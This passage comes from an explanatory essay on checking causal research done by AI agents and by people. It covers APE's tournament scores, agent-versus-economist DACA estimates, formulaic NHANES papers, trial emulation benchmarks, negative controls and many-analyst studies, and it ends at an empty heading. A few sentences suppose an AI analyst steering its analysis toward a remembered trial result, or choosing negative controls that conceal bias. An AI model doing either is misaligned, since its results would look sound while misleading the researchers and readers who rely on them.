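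So far, most of the scrutiny of APE's output has also come from AI systems. The project planned to have people evaluate the papers once it had 1,000 of them. In May, after it had passed that number, Zampa was still recommending human evaluation as an improvement. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* links to an outside examination of 651 APE papers for p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). The examination used Claude Code to extract the papers, which were then sent to OpenAI for analysis. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, quotes the project's warning that its papers have not been peer reviewed and should not guide policy.

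APE's research is easier to check in some ways than most human research because APE publishes its papers, code, data, intermediate versions and failures. An outsider who finds ten striking results can therefore see how many attempts produced them, which is rarely possible with journal articles.

### Scores on crowded and sparse topics

Zampa used the tournament to ask whether AI systems write better papers on topics that economists have already covered extensively. To measure coverage, Zampa took about 1.67 million economics abstracts from 2000 onwards. A language model converted each of these, and the abstract of each APE paper, into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. Each paper's score was then an average over its 100 nearest neighbours:

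support = average of exp((s − 1)/τ)

Here s is the similarity between two abstracts (at most 1), and τ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence falls as similarity decreases. With τ = 0.10, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with similarity 0.7 counts for 0.05. A paper gets a high score if its abstract is very similar to many existing ones.

Zampa compared these scores with the papers' Elo ratings, a second measure of tournament performance, borrowed from chess. AI papers averaged 1263 and human papers 1743. Among the 928 AI papers with usable match records, an increase of one standard deviation in support was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% interval 6.9 to 83.1). Under the usual Elo formula, a 45-point advantage gives a 56% chance of winning. The difference is modest, about a tenth of the average gap between AI and human papers. The association was positive for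 all six values of τ that Zampa tried.

For the 41 human papers, the estimate was 10.8 points, with an interval from −34.3 to 56.0. That interval includes 45, so these results don't establish that crowded topics help AI systems but make no difference to people. When Zampa tested the difference directly, the interval for Elo ran from −35.0 to 178.1, which includes zero. With the TrueSkill ranking score, the difference was barely statistically significant.

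The pattern among AI papers, if it is real, has at least three possible explanations. The agents may do better work where they have many examples to follow, or the judge may prefer papers that resemble what it has already seen. Zampa leans towards the first explanation because the human papers show no clear pattern, but calls the evidence suggestive. Economists may also concentrate on topics with good data, which help any analyst.

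If the agents really do worse on topics with few earlier studies, their errors are most common where readers have the least to check them against. If the judge just favors familiar work, the scores are a weaker measure of quality on any topic. Either way, a high score for a paper on a heavily studied topic poorly predicts how the same system would do on a question nobody has studied.

### The same question for people and AI agents

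APE's tournament compares papers on different questions. A more direct comparison gives people and AI agents the same question and the same data. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025) provides the human results for such a comparison. In that study, 146 research teams estimated how much DACA (Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals) changed full-time employment among people eligible for it. DACA is a US programme, begun in 2012, that lets some immigrants who arrived as children without legal status work and stay for renewable periods.

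Each team did the task three times. The first time they had few constraints, the second time they had to follow a common research design, and the third time they also received data that the organisers had cleaned. The interquartile range below is the width of the middle half of the results.

| Stage | Interquartile range of estimated effects | Interquartile range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Few constraints | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
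| Common research design | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| Common design and cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points | effectively 0 |

A spread of 3.1 points is large enough to affect a decision. If the middle half of the estimates ran from 1 to 4.1 points, for example, one team could report an effect four times as large as another's. The common design did not reduce the spread, and Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this largely to teams that did not follow it properly. Cleaning the data for everyone helped more, although a spread of 2.4 points remained even with the same people in every sample. Choices such as whom to count as eligible and what to do with missing answers seldom get much attention in published papers, but here they mattered at least as much as the choice of design.

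In a 2026 Federal Reserve working paper, Serafin Grundl gave three agentic AI systems the same data, instructions and sequence of tasks as the human teams, according to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026). The systems were Codex with GPT-5.4, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

According to Grundl's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the median estimates of people and AI systems were generally similar. Different runs of the AI systems still gave substantially different estimates, but more of the human estimates were far from the middle.

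The narrower tails are probably an advantage, because some of the extreme human estimates may come from coding mistakes or misread instructions, which agents may make less often. The similar medians are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true effect of DACA on employment. In the last two stages, all teams were supposed to use the same design. If that design compares eligible people with a group whose employment was going to change differently anyway, its error will shift every estimate in the same direction, and people and AI systems could agree closely on a wrong answer. The newer models may also have seen discussion of the human study during training, since it came out in 2025.

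Grundl also had GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rank submissions in 300 groups, each with one human submission and one from each of the three AI systems. Each reviewer read the code and write-ups and wrote a report on all 300 groups. On average, all three reviewers ranked GPT-5.4's submissions first, GPT-5.3-Codex's second, Opus 4.6's third and the human submissions last.

Favouritism towards a model's own submissions does not explain this well, because Gemini had no submission and Opus 4.6 ranked the Opus submissions third. The models may still share a preference for how language models write and organise code. No person ranked the submissions, so the exercise doesn't show whether economists would agree. Economists' rankings would not establish the size of DACA's effect either, but they would show whether the AI reviewers favoured qualities that specialists also value.

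Grundl concludes that agentic systems will allow economists to scale up empirical research. The comparison supports this if scaling up means producing estimates similar to an average team's, with fewer extreme ones. To learn how often the estimates are right, researchers need questions with known answers. For some of these, the right answer should be that the data are insufficient to determine the effect, as in the bottom row of the table for the useless treatment. Neither exercise tests whether agents recognize such questions. The 146 teams and the agents all had to report an effect, and APE's tournament ranks finished papers, so an agent gains nothing there by concluding that its question has no answer in the available records.

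### A surge of single-factor health papers

APE labels its papers as AI-generated and keeps them on its own site. In epidemiology, the number of formulaic papers in ordinary journals has risen rapidly, and their authors rarely say how much of the work an AI system did.

Many of these papers use NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which interviews and examines several thousand Americans a year and makes most of the results free to download. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) identified 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as a blood measurement, to a single health condition. About 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October.

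A single-factor paper is easy to write because only the names of the variables need to change. A hundred factors and twenty conditions give 2,000 possible papers. Even if none of the factors were related to any of the conditions, about 100 of those papers would have a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Authors can get more significant results by choosing which years to include. A survey with ten two-year rounds has 55 possible runs of consecutive rounds. Suchak and colleagues found papers that used only some of the available years without a clear reason.

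False-discovery correction deals with this kind of accident. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real association. In the standard version, an analyst ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the results up to that rank. With 28 tests, the threshold is about 0.0018 at the first rank and about 0.023 at the thirteenth. Under suitable conditions, no more than 5% of the results kept will be false on average.

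Suchak and colleagues applied a correction for multiple testing to 28 papers about depression, and 13 of the associations remained significant. The other 15 may still be real, since a weak association can fail the test. The correction may also have been too lenient, because it counted only published associations. If researchers had tested hundreds of others and dropped them, the threshold should have been much stricter. APE's public record of failures would help with this problem, but NHANES papers have no equivalent.

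The 13 results that survived the correction are not necessarily causal, because it removes results that chance could explain but does not account for confounders. NHANES also measures most things about a person at about the same time, so an analyst often cannot tell whether a poor diet led to depression or the reverse.

A further count found 411 redundant papers, which repeated associations already reported from the same survey. They could mislead someone who counts studies, because papers that analyse the same participants share the same chance variation as well as the same confounders. Fisher's complaint about "mere repetitions" fits these papers far better than it fit the smoking studies, which questioned different people.

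Other datasets show similar growth. Spick and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 36 health datasets, and the problem is not confined to NHANES.

The evidence that AI caused the surge is mostly circumstantial. Researchers infer its use largely because the papers multiplied after capable chatbots became widely available and follow a template that a chatbot could easily fill in. Other causes could produce the same pattern. Software that downloads and prepares NHANES data makes the work faster with or without a language model. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of manuscripts, used templates before chatbots existed, and universities that reward the number of publications give people a reason to buy. AI probably sped up an existing practice, but researchers cannot tell from the counts how many of the 341 papers an AI system helped to write, or how much it did in each.

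Publishers including PLOS and Frontiers have tightened their rules for papers that rely on open health datasets. One of the stricter rules requires authors to confirm a result with independent data. This helps guard against chance findings, because a fluke in one survey is unlikely to recur in another. It protects much less against confounding. If people with healthy habits take more vitamins in both surveys, vitamins will look protective in both. An AI analyst can also run the same regression on a second survey almost as easily as on the first, so the rule may reduce submissions less than editors hope.

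## Testing a method where the true effect is known

An analyst who cannot test a causal claim can sometimes test the method that produced it. To calibrate the method, she runs it on questions with known answers, measures its errors, and uses them to judge how much to trust it on the new question. A cook can check a kitchen scale the same way, using a one-kilogram weight. If the scale shows 1.1 kilograms, it probably also reads too high for a bag of flour, though the error could be different for something much heavier.

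The known answers usually come from randomised trials, or from pairs of things that nobody believes are causally related, such as a heart drug and ingrown toenails.

### A job programme with an experimental answer

The economist Robert LaLonde published the classic test in 1986. In the mid-1970s a US programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave people with poor job prospects a guaranteed job for nine to eighteen months. Its organisers assigned places at random, so LaLonde could directly compare men who got a place with men who did not. Those who got one earned about $886 more in 1978. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do.

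The men in the surveys were much better off than the participants before the programme began. In 1978, the participants earned over $15,000 less than one survey group, so a simple comparison would suggest that the programme greatly reduced their earnings. Adjusting for age, schooling and past earnings removed much of this gap, but the estimates varied with the choice of standard adjustment, and many were far from the experimental estimate of $886. Some of these inaccurate estimates also passed the usual statistical checks.

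Later economists used the same data to test newer methods. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took a subset of the men with a longer record of past earnings, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They matched participants to survey men with similar propensity scores, the estimated probability of joining the programme given a person's recorded characteristics. With the largest survey groups, their matching estimates came within a few hundred dollars of the experimental effect. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended heavily on which men and which variables the analyst included.

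In 2024 Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu tried a range of modern methods and found that the estimates largely agreed once the analysis included only comparable people. But they also often found an effect in placebo tests, which used earnings from before the programme began. The estimates could agree because they all omitted the same confounders.

A single benchmark also becomes less informative as researchers reuse it. Everyone who has worked on these data since 1986 has known the right answer, and if they try enough methods, someone will find one that reproduces it. A fair test needs many known answers, preferably ones the analyst has not seen.

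### Starting the clock at the right moment

Medicine has the largest supply of known answers, because researchers have run so many trials. To use them, analysts rely on target trial emulation. They first write a trial protocol that specifies who is eligible, which treatments are compared, when follow-up begins and ends, what counts as an outcome, and what the estimand is. They then find eligible people in medical records, group them by the treatment they started, and follow them from that day. They cannot copy the random assignment, so they adjust for recorded confounders.

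Hormone therapy shows why the protocol matters. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, women who took hormones after the menopause had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who did not. The Women's Health Initiative assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and found that heart disease was more common among those on hormones. It stopped this part of its trial early, in 2002. In the final analysis, the hazard ratio (the rate of heart disease in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group) was 1.24 overall and 1.81 in the first year.

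Women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier, so many epidemiologists blamed the error on confounding. But part of it came from when the earlier studies started counting heart attacks. Suppose 20 women in every 1,000 will have a heart attack within four years whether or not they take hormones. Without hormones, five have one each year, but with hormones, all 20 have one in the first year. A study that compares women who have already taken hormones for a year with women who take none will count 0 heart attacks against 15 over the next three years, and the drug will seem to prevent every heart attack.

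In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as a series of imitation trials, each starting follow-up when women began hormones. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years (95% interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole period (0.78 to 1.18). The apparent 40% protection disappeared, although the nurses and the recorded confounders were the same. The overall estimate was still lower than the randomised trial's, and the team knew that trial's result before they began.

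*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies. This timing error arises when an analyst credits a treatment with time that patients had to survive to receive it. The paper also describes a Swedish study that emulated a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation gave mortality hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial, while traditional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

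An AI analyst that always writes the protocol first would avoid many of these errors, and a reviewer can check the protocol without knowing the answer.

### How often emulations match trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the best-known set of comparisons. The project, RCT-DUPLICATE, used US insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team registered a protocol before looking at outcomes, then matched people starting one drug with people starting another, aiming to balance the groups on more than 100 characteristics.

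One of the trials, LEADER, tested a diabetes drug and found a hazard ratio of 0.87 for major cardiovascular events. In the claims data the ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after it, so matching removed most of the error. Results across all the trials were more mixed.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and emulation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
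| Emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

Even a flawless emulation's estimate would sometimes fall outside the trial's interval, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for the middle row. If both studies estimated the same true effect with equal precision, the emulation's estimate would fall inside the trial's interval about 83% of the time. With a very large database, the figure would approach 95%. So 88% is about as good as any method could do, while 50% is clearly too low to be explained by chance variation alone.

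This measure is also too lenient when the trial is small. In PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.59 to 2.79. An emulation's estimate could have meant that one drug nearly halved the risk or more than doubled it, and it would still have counted as agreeing with the trial.

Some of the failures were serious. IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, found a hazard ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.90. The emulation gave 1.13, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.23, so a doctor who relied on the claims data would have thought the better treatment was the worse one.

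How reassuring the closely emulated trials are depends on whether an analyst can recognise them in advance. The team defined "close" after doing the work. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) examined 29 of the pairs and found three reasons that accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance. Some treatments began in hospital, where claims data do not capture them. Some trials made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice. And some drugs took so long to work that many ordinary patients had already stopped taking them. These findings are useful, but Heyard and colleagues chose among 1,024 combinations of ten characteristics with only 29 pairs to fit. They used cross-validation to guard against overfitting and still called the analysis exploratory.

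The 2026 review by Wang, Tang and colleagues is a better test because it applied the same definition of closeness to 106 pairs, most of them from other projects. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. Closeness therefore helps to predict agreement, though less well than in the original set. Stopping an existing medicine, one of the three reasons in the earlier analysis, made no difference this time. The emulations' hazard ratios were not much too high or too low on average, but about one in six differed from the trial's by a factor of more than 1.4.

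Analyses that use less detailed records and simpler designs agree much less closely with trials. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) compared 141 cancer trials with analyses of a national registry covering the same kinds of patients. After adjustment, the correlation between the registry and trial results was only 0.26. For 57 of the 92 trials that found no significant difference in survival, the adjusted registry analysis found a significant one. The registry had no laboratory results and no measure of how well patients could function day to day, which doctors consider when deciding who can tolerate a harsh treatment. Kumar and colleagues found no feature of a trial that predicted whether the registry analysis would agree with it.

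An unbiased emulation can still fail to match a trial if the two include different mixes of patients. *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials* (Wiener, Latour and colleagues, 2026) simulated a liver drug with a risk ratio of 0.5 in mild disease and 0.9 in severe disease, where untreated patients had risks of 15% and 25%. From those figures, the correct ratio would be about 0.64 for a trial in which a quarter of patients have severe disease and 0.75 for a study in which half do. Many emulations let people enter at several visits to gain precision. This brings in more severe cases, so the emulation estimates the effect in a slightly different population.

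This makes the benchmarks harder to use. When an emulation fails to match the trial, its defenders can nearly always point to some difference in patients or treatment, and sometimes they will be right. The explanation should count only if they named the difference before seeing the result.

### Study designs in ecology

Ecologists have fewer trials to use as benchmarks, so Alec Christie and colleagues compared designs with one another. In a 2020 paper, they took 49 environmental datasets that were detailed enough to analyse in more than one way and examined what result a simpler study of the same site would have given.

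Suppose a conservation group restores a wetland, and the count of a bird species there rises from 40 to 50. At a similar unrestored wetland, the count rises from 60 to 66.

| Design | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 50 − 40 | +10 |
| Restored against unrestored | 50 − 66 | −16 |
| Both together | (50 − 40) − (66 − 60) | +4 |

The last row is difference-in-differences, which ecologists call a before-after-control-impact design. Christie and colleagues found that this design and randomised ones usually gave less biased estimates than simpler designs. Only 23% of the conservation studies and 36% of the social science studies they surveyed used either type.

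Nobody knows the true effect in field data of this kind, so the comparison shows only how far estimates from simple designs differ from those of better designs, which may also be wrong. That is still enough to rank the designs. A reader with a thousand AI-generated ecological analyses could reasonably start by setting aside any that have no measurements from before the change.

### Negative controls

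When there is no trial to compare with, an analyst can test a method on pairs of treatments and outcomes where the treatment should have no effect. Epidemiologists call these negative controls. If the method finds that a blood pressure drug causes ingrown toenails, something other than the drug is producing the association. Perhaps people who take the drug see doctors more often, so their ingrown toenails are more likely to be diagnosed. Testing a few dozen such pairs shows how large the method's errors tend to be.

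Suppose a study reports a log risk ratio of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. Taking logarithms makes a doubling and a halving of risk equally far from zero, and 0.30 corresponds to a risk about 35% higher. The usual test divides one by the other:

z = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.0

Anything beyond about 2 counts as statistically significant, so this looks like strong evidence. Now the analyst runs the same method on the negative controls, where every log risk ratio should be zero. They average 0.10, and after she allows for random error in each, they vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15. So the method tends to find harm where there is none, and by an amount that changes from one question to the next. She subtracts the average bias and adds its spread to the uncertainty:

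z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.20 / 0.18 ≈ 1.1

If the drug did nothing, a method with these errors would produce a result this extreme more than a quarter of the time. More records would not make the finding statistically significant, because even with no random error, z would be 0.20 / 0.15, or about 1.3.

Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed this method for drug safety research. In a 2014 paper, they copied three published study designs and applied each to drugs that nobody believed to cause the outcome being studied. The designs produced significant results far more often than the 5% expected by chance, and calibration brought the rate back to about 5%. They also applied the correction to the wider literature and estimated that at least 54% of results reported as significant at the 5% level would no longer be significant. This estimate assumes that the errors in other studies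 are about as large as those in the three they copied.

In 2018 they extended the method to confidence intervals. Calibrating intervals requires cases with a known effect above zero, so they created these by adding artificial outcomes to the negative controls. The calibrated 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In another 2018 paper they compared depression treatments across a large set of outcomes, using one standard method to estimate 17,718 hazard ratios, which they then calibrated. The results agreed with four of the five trial findings available for comparison.

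That last study is a reasonable model for anyone who plans to produce many causal claims. A person might be reluctant to run fifty extra analyses to check one result, but an AI analyst can run them easily. A reader who could not have named the confounders can still see that the toenail result is wrong.

The weakness of this method is that suitable controls are hard to choose. Their true effect must be zero, which someone has to judge from existing knowledge, and they must share the biases of the question being studied. For example, if frail patients avoid a drug, and frailty causes heart attacks but not ingrown toenails, a test on ingrown toenails will correctly find no effect even though the heart attack estimate is wrong. An AI analyst that picks its own controls could, intentionally or not, pick ones that fail to reveal the bias, so someone else should choose them before seeing any results.

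### What evaluations of AI agents have measured

Several groups have built AI agents that carry out target trial emulations, but the published evaluations mostly measure whether an agent follows instructions.

*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the Mayo Clinic that turns a study protocol into database queries. The researchers tested it on synthetic hospital databases and counted a run as successful if all five required outputs, such as the list of eligible patients, matched a reference. On the three harder databases, the agent succeeded in 137 of 144 runs, compared with 87 for a version that searched the same library of instructions less selectively.

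The evaluation also shows that code can run without error and still produce wrong results. An adapted version of a rival agent, HealthFlow, ran without error in 41 of 48 attempts on the largest database, but produced a fully correct set of outputs only once. In 23 of those runs, it returned an empty list of patients when the reference list was not empty. That error is easy to spot, but a list built on the wrong date or the wrong treatment record might look normal.

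*From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models convert written study descriptions into settings for standard analysis software. Accuracy ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for studies written with that software in mind, and from 0.82 to 0.95 for other studies. The models had the most trouble with the follow-up window, which two of the smaller models got right only 53% of the time on the second group of studies. Mistakes in this setting can be serious, as the misplaced window in the hormone studies showed.

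These tests matter because an agent that selects the wrong patients can estimate the right effect only by luck. But the tests score the agent against a human analyst's reading of the protocol, so an agent could score 100% by following a protocol that leaves out an important confounder.

Netflix came closer to testing the estimates. InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026) describes two agents, one that runs the analysis and one that criticises it. Netflix tested them on data from the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference competition and found them "competitive" with benchmark systems. The organisers of these competitions generate outcomes by computer, so they know the true effect. However, they have usually made sure that the recorded variables are enough to remove the confounding, which an analyst of real data cannot assume.

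In a case study, Netflix asked how new kinds of entertainment, such as games, affect whether subscribers stay. A Claude model that received only the analysis plan chose a simple linear regression. In the two-agent version, the critic pointed out a failed placebo test and that early adopters might have been unusually loyal customers, and the resulting estimate was a quarter the size of the first. The lower estimate is easier to believe, but the true effect is unknown and might be zero.

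*TrialCalibre* (2025) proposes a system of agents that would emulate a trial with a known result, measure the gap between their estimate and that result, and use it to adjust the estimate for a related question that no trial has addressed. The system is still a plan, with no results yet. It would also have to account for the possibility that the agents had already been exposed to the trial's result.

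### When the analyst may already know the answer

Language models learn from text that includes journal abstracts, trial registries and news reports, so a model that emulates a famous trial was probably trained on its result. The LaLonde data have the same problem, because popular statistical software includes them and textbooks print the answer, $1,794.

A model might recite the number, which a reviewer could catch by rerunning the code. It is harder to catch a model when the number influences its choices. Suppose a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80 and the model can recall it. When its first analysis gives 1.05, it looks for a mistake, tightens the eligibility rules and adds a variable. When the ratio reaches 0.83, it stops. Each change is defensible and the code is sound, but on a question without a trial the same model would have stopped at its first answer.

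People can do this too. All the emulations in the review by Wang, Tang and colleagues came after the trial they copied was published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol. The review contrasts them with earlier work by Lars Hemkens and colleagues on 16 cases where the observational study came out before the trial. Those observational studies markedly overstated the benefits of treatment, with a pooled ratio of 1.31 between the observational and trial results. They also used older designs, and the published comparisons cannot show whether their worse record comes from the designs, the lack of hindsight, or both.

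Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, offers a way to measure what a language model knows about trial results without any patient records. He assembled 9,996 comparisons between treatment and control groups from 7,207 registered trials, and asked models to predict the difference in outcomes from the protocol alone, for 878 of the more recent ones. Each model made two predictions, one with the treatment named and one with it hidden. Koyun defines a score called interventional skill:

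skill = 1 − (average squared error with the treatment named / average squared error with it hidden)

Claude Sonnet 5's predictions had 57% less error than a trivial guess when it knew the treatment, and 46% less when the treatment was hidden, because much of the result can be predicted from the disease and the outcome measure. Its skill, meaning the share of the remaining error that knowing the treatment removed, was therefore 1 − 0.43/0.54, or about 0.20, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.31. When Koyun swapped the labels of the two groups, the model reversed the direction of its prediction in 86% of cases, which shows that it was using the information about treatment.

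This could reflect medical understanding or memory. To distinguish them, Koyun used Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model whose knowledge stops in December 2023. Its skill was 0.08 on the full test and 0.01 on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after that date. Memorisation would produce such a drop, but the interval for the later trials runs from −0.10 to 0.12, and Koyun concludes that these trials can neither confirm nor exclude memorisation.

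Hiding drug names from an AI analyst working with patient records is an obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. A language model given prompts with the treatment hidden still named the right class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The analyst also needs to know the drug to think of the reasons doctors prescribe it, which are often the main confounders.

### Sealing estimates before trials report

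A cleaner solution is to use trials whose results do not yet exist. An organiser would list running trials that compare treatments already in ordinary use, so that records of those treatments are available. Before any result is public, each AI analyst and human team would analyse the same data and deposit its protocol, code, estimate and interval with someone independent. When a trial's results are published, the organiser would score everyone against them.

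The organiser should fix the list of trials in advance and publish every score, or people will hear only about the successes. Entrants should be allowed to answer that the records cannot settle the question, and should earn credit when that answer is sensible. They should also say beforehand how the patients in the records differ from those in the trial, and in which direction this would shift the result, so that they can't come up with a convenient explanation afterwards. Entrants should all run the same set of negative controls. If those controls predict which estimates miss, readers can use them to check estimates where no trial is planned.

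Human analysts have already estimated effects before trial results were public. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this for two of its 32 trials. For CAROLINA, a comparison of diabetes drugs, the team estimated a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, the team estimated 1.35 and the trial found 1.28. *Assessing the use of observational methods and real-world data* (Wallach, Deng and colleagues, 2023) also describes emulating two trials that were still under way.

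Both RCT-DUPLICATE predictions were good, but two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. Neither trial found a clear difference between its treatments, and PRONOUNCE's result was so imprecise that it would have been hard to make a prediction that disagreed with it. With 40 successes in 50 trials, the plausible range for the success rate would narrow to between 66% and 90%, enough to tell a useful analyst from a poor one.

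Finding 50 suitable trials would take some time. Many large trials test drugs that are not yet on sale, so there are no records to analyse. Language models also change faster than trials finish, so a score might describe a model that nobody uses any more. The organiser can reduce this problem by accepting new entries until the day a result comes out, as long as the later entrants have not seen leaked or interim findings. A model released in the final month could then be tested on the same trial as one released three years earlier.

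### Questions that no trial can answer

Sealed estimates would show how well an AI analyst does on questions that a trial can answer. They would be weaker evidence of its performance where no trial is possible, which is where people need it most.

The benchmarks in medicine are unusually favourable. Wang and Schneeweiss call their trials "highly selected" because they kept only those whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders could be measured in the claims data. Of the 106 comparisons in the 2026 review, 99 concerned drugs, and the reviewers excluded behaviour, lifestyle and policy as too hard to define and measure. People who start one diabetes drug resemble people who start another, since both groups have diabetes and a doctor treating it, whereas smokers and non-smokers differ in dozens of ways. An analyst who is right nine times out of ten about diabetes drugs may do far worse on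 diet or air pollution.

Accuracy varies even within medicine. In the same review, emulations gave hazard ratios that were 0.76 times those of the trials for blood clots and 1.20 times those of the trials for respiratory outcomes. Since the direction of the error differs between these outcomes, a correction based on drug trials can't be assumed to hold for the effect of a school closure.

Negative controls can be used in more settings, because an analyst can find them in the same records used to study the original question. In 1992 George Davey Smith and colleagues reported that, among men screened for a large American heart study, smokers were more likely than non-smokers to be murdered. Smoking almost certainly didn't cause the excess murders, so they give some idea of how much smokers' lives differed in other ways. The excess was far smaller than that for lung cancer, and making this comparison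 didn't require a trial of smoking.

Testing a method against known effects becomes harder with fewer cases. A researcher with millions of patients can test hundreds of pairs whose true effect is known, while one who studies interest rates has a few dozen countries and a handful of recessions. Economists more often test their models by how well they forecast. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) argue in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* that an analyst should sometimes conclude that the data cannot support a causal answer, and that flexible AI methods do not change this.

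Calibration is therefore more useful for rejecting an AI analyst than for approving one. If the analyst gets a third of well-recorded drug comparisons wrong, we have little reason to trust it on harder questions with worse records.

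## Many defensible analyses of the same data, in ecology and elsewhere

Ecologists have few trials to calibrate their methods against, and for claims about whole landscapes they often have none. To test experimentally whether removing hedgerows reduces bird numbers across a farming region, a team would have to find many similar regions, get consent from everyone who farms them, destroy hedgerows in some of them, and count birds for perhaps a decade. Researchers who manage to treat a whole ecosystem usually treat only one. In 1973 David Schindler's team divided a Canadian lake with a curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves but phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus soon turned green with algae. The comparison was persuasive because the two halves had been the same lake until then, but a farming region cannot be divided this way.

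Ecologists work from field records and have to decide how to analyse them. An analyst who studies hedgerows and birds can count individual birds, breeding pairs or species. She can measure the hedgerows within 100 metres, 500 metres or a kilometre of each count. She must also choose which years to include, which other features of the farms to adjust for, and how to treat neighbouring farms that resemble each other. If each of these five choices has three sensible options, there are 3⁵ = 243 different analyses. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of analysing the same data.

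Disagreement among defensible analyses differs from error and fraud, such as counting the same bird twice or inventing a count, which a checker could point to. All 243 analyses might be free of such faults and still disagree. This disagreement also differs from sampling noise, the variation that would arise if the observers had visited other farms or gone out on other days. More data reduces sampling noise, but the analyst must still choose whether to count birds or species.

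Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a standard formula. If D is the data and M is the method of analysis, then

Var(estimate) = E_M[Var_D(estimate | M)] + Var_M(E_D[estimate | M])

The first term is how much a result would vary with fresh data under a fixed method, averaged over methods. The second is how much the methods' average results differ. An ordinary standard error covers only the first. Suppose each analysis has a standard error of 1 point, and the methods' average results have a standard deviation of 2 points. The total standard deviation is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 points, but a paper with one analysis would report a standard error of 1 point.

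### Blue tits and eucalyptus seedlings

In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Elliot Gould and colleagues measured this variation in ecology. They recruited 174 teams, totaling 246 analysts, and gave them one of two unpublished datasets. The questions were whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The teams produced 141 usable estimates for the nestlings and 85 for the seedlings.

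On average, blue tit nestlings with more siblings clearly grew less, but the estimates ranged from large negative effects to almost none, and some were statistically significant in the opposite direction. For eucalyptus, the average effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. Most estimates lay between weakly negative and weakly positive, with a few extreme outliers, and about a third were statistically significant in one direction or the other. Someone who read only one blue tit analysis would probably have learned the right direction of the effect but not its size, and a single eucalyptus analysis might not have reliably shown either.

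Gould and colleagues also had other researchers rate the methods. Analyses with unusual results did not receive clearly worse ratings than those near the average, nor did they use clearly different sets of variables. So a referee judging only the quality of the method would have had little chance of spotting the unusual results. Results also varied among the 146 economics teams that studied DACA, so the problem is not limited to ecology.

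A much broader project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study, and other researchers assessed whether their statistics were appropriate. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release on the project from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, reports that most reanalyses supported the original claim. However, effect sizes often differed, and the analysts all matched the original result in only about a third of cases. The release also calls the analysts' conclusions "completely different" from the original ones, which contradicts its own summary of the findings.

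Observational studies were less robust than experiments. The release attributes this to more complex data, which leave analysts more options. That is plausible, because an analyst of a trial can compare the randomly assigned groups directly, while an analyst of observational records must also decide which confounders to adjust for and how. But some of the gap could arise because the two kinds of study address different questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* describes itself as exploratory and cautiously concludes that readers should not simply assume a single analysis is robust.

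### Identical agents, different answers

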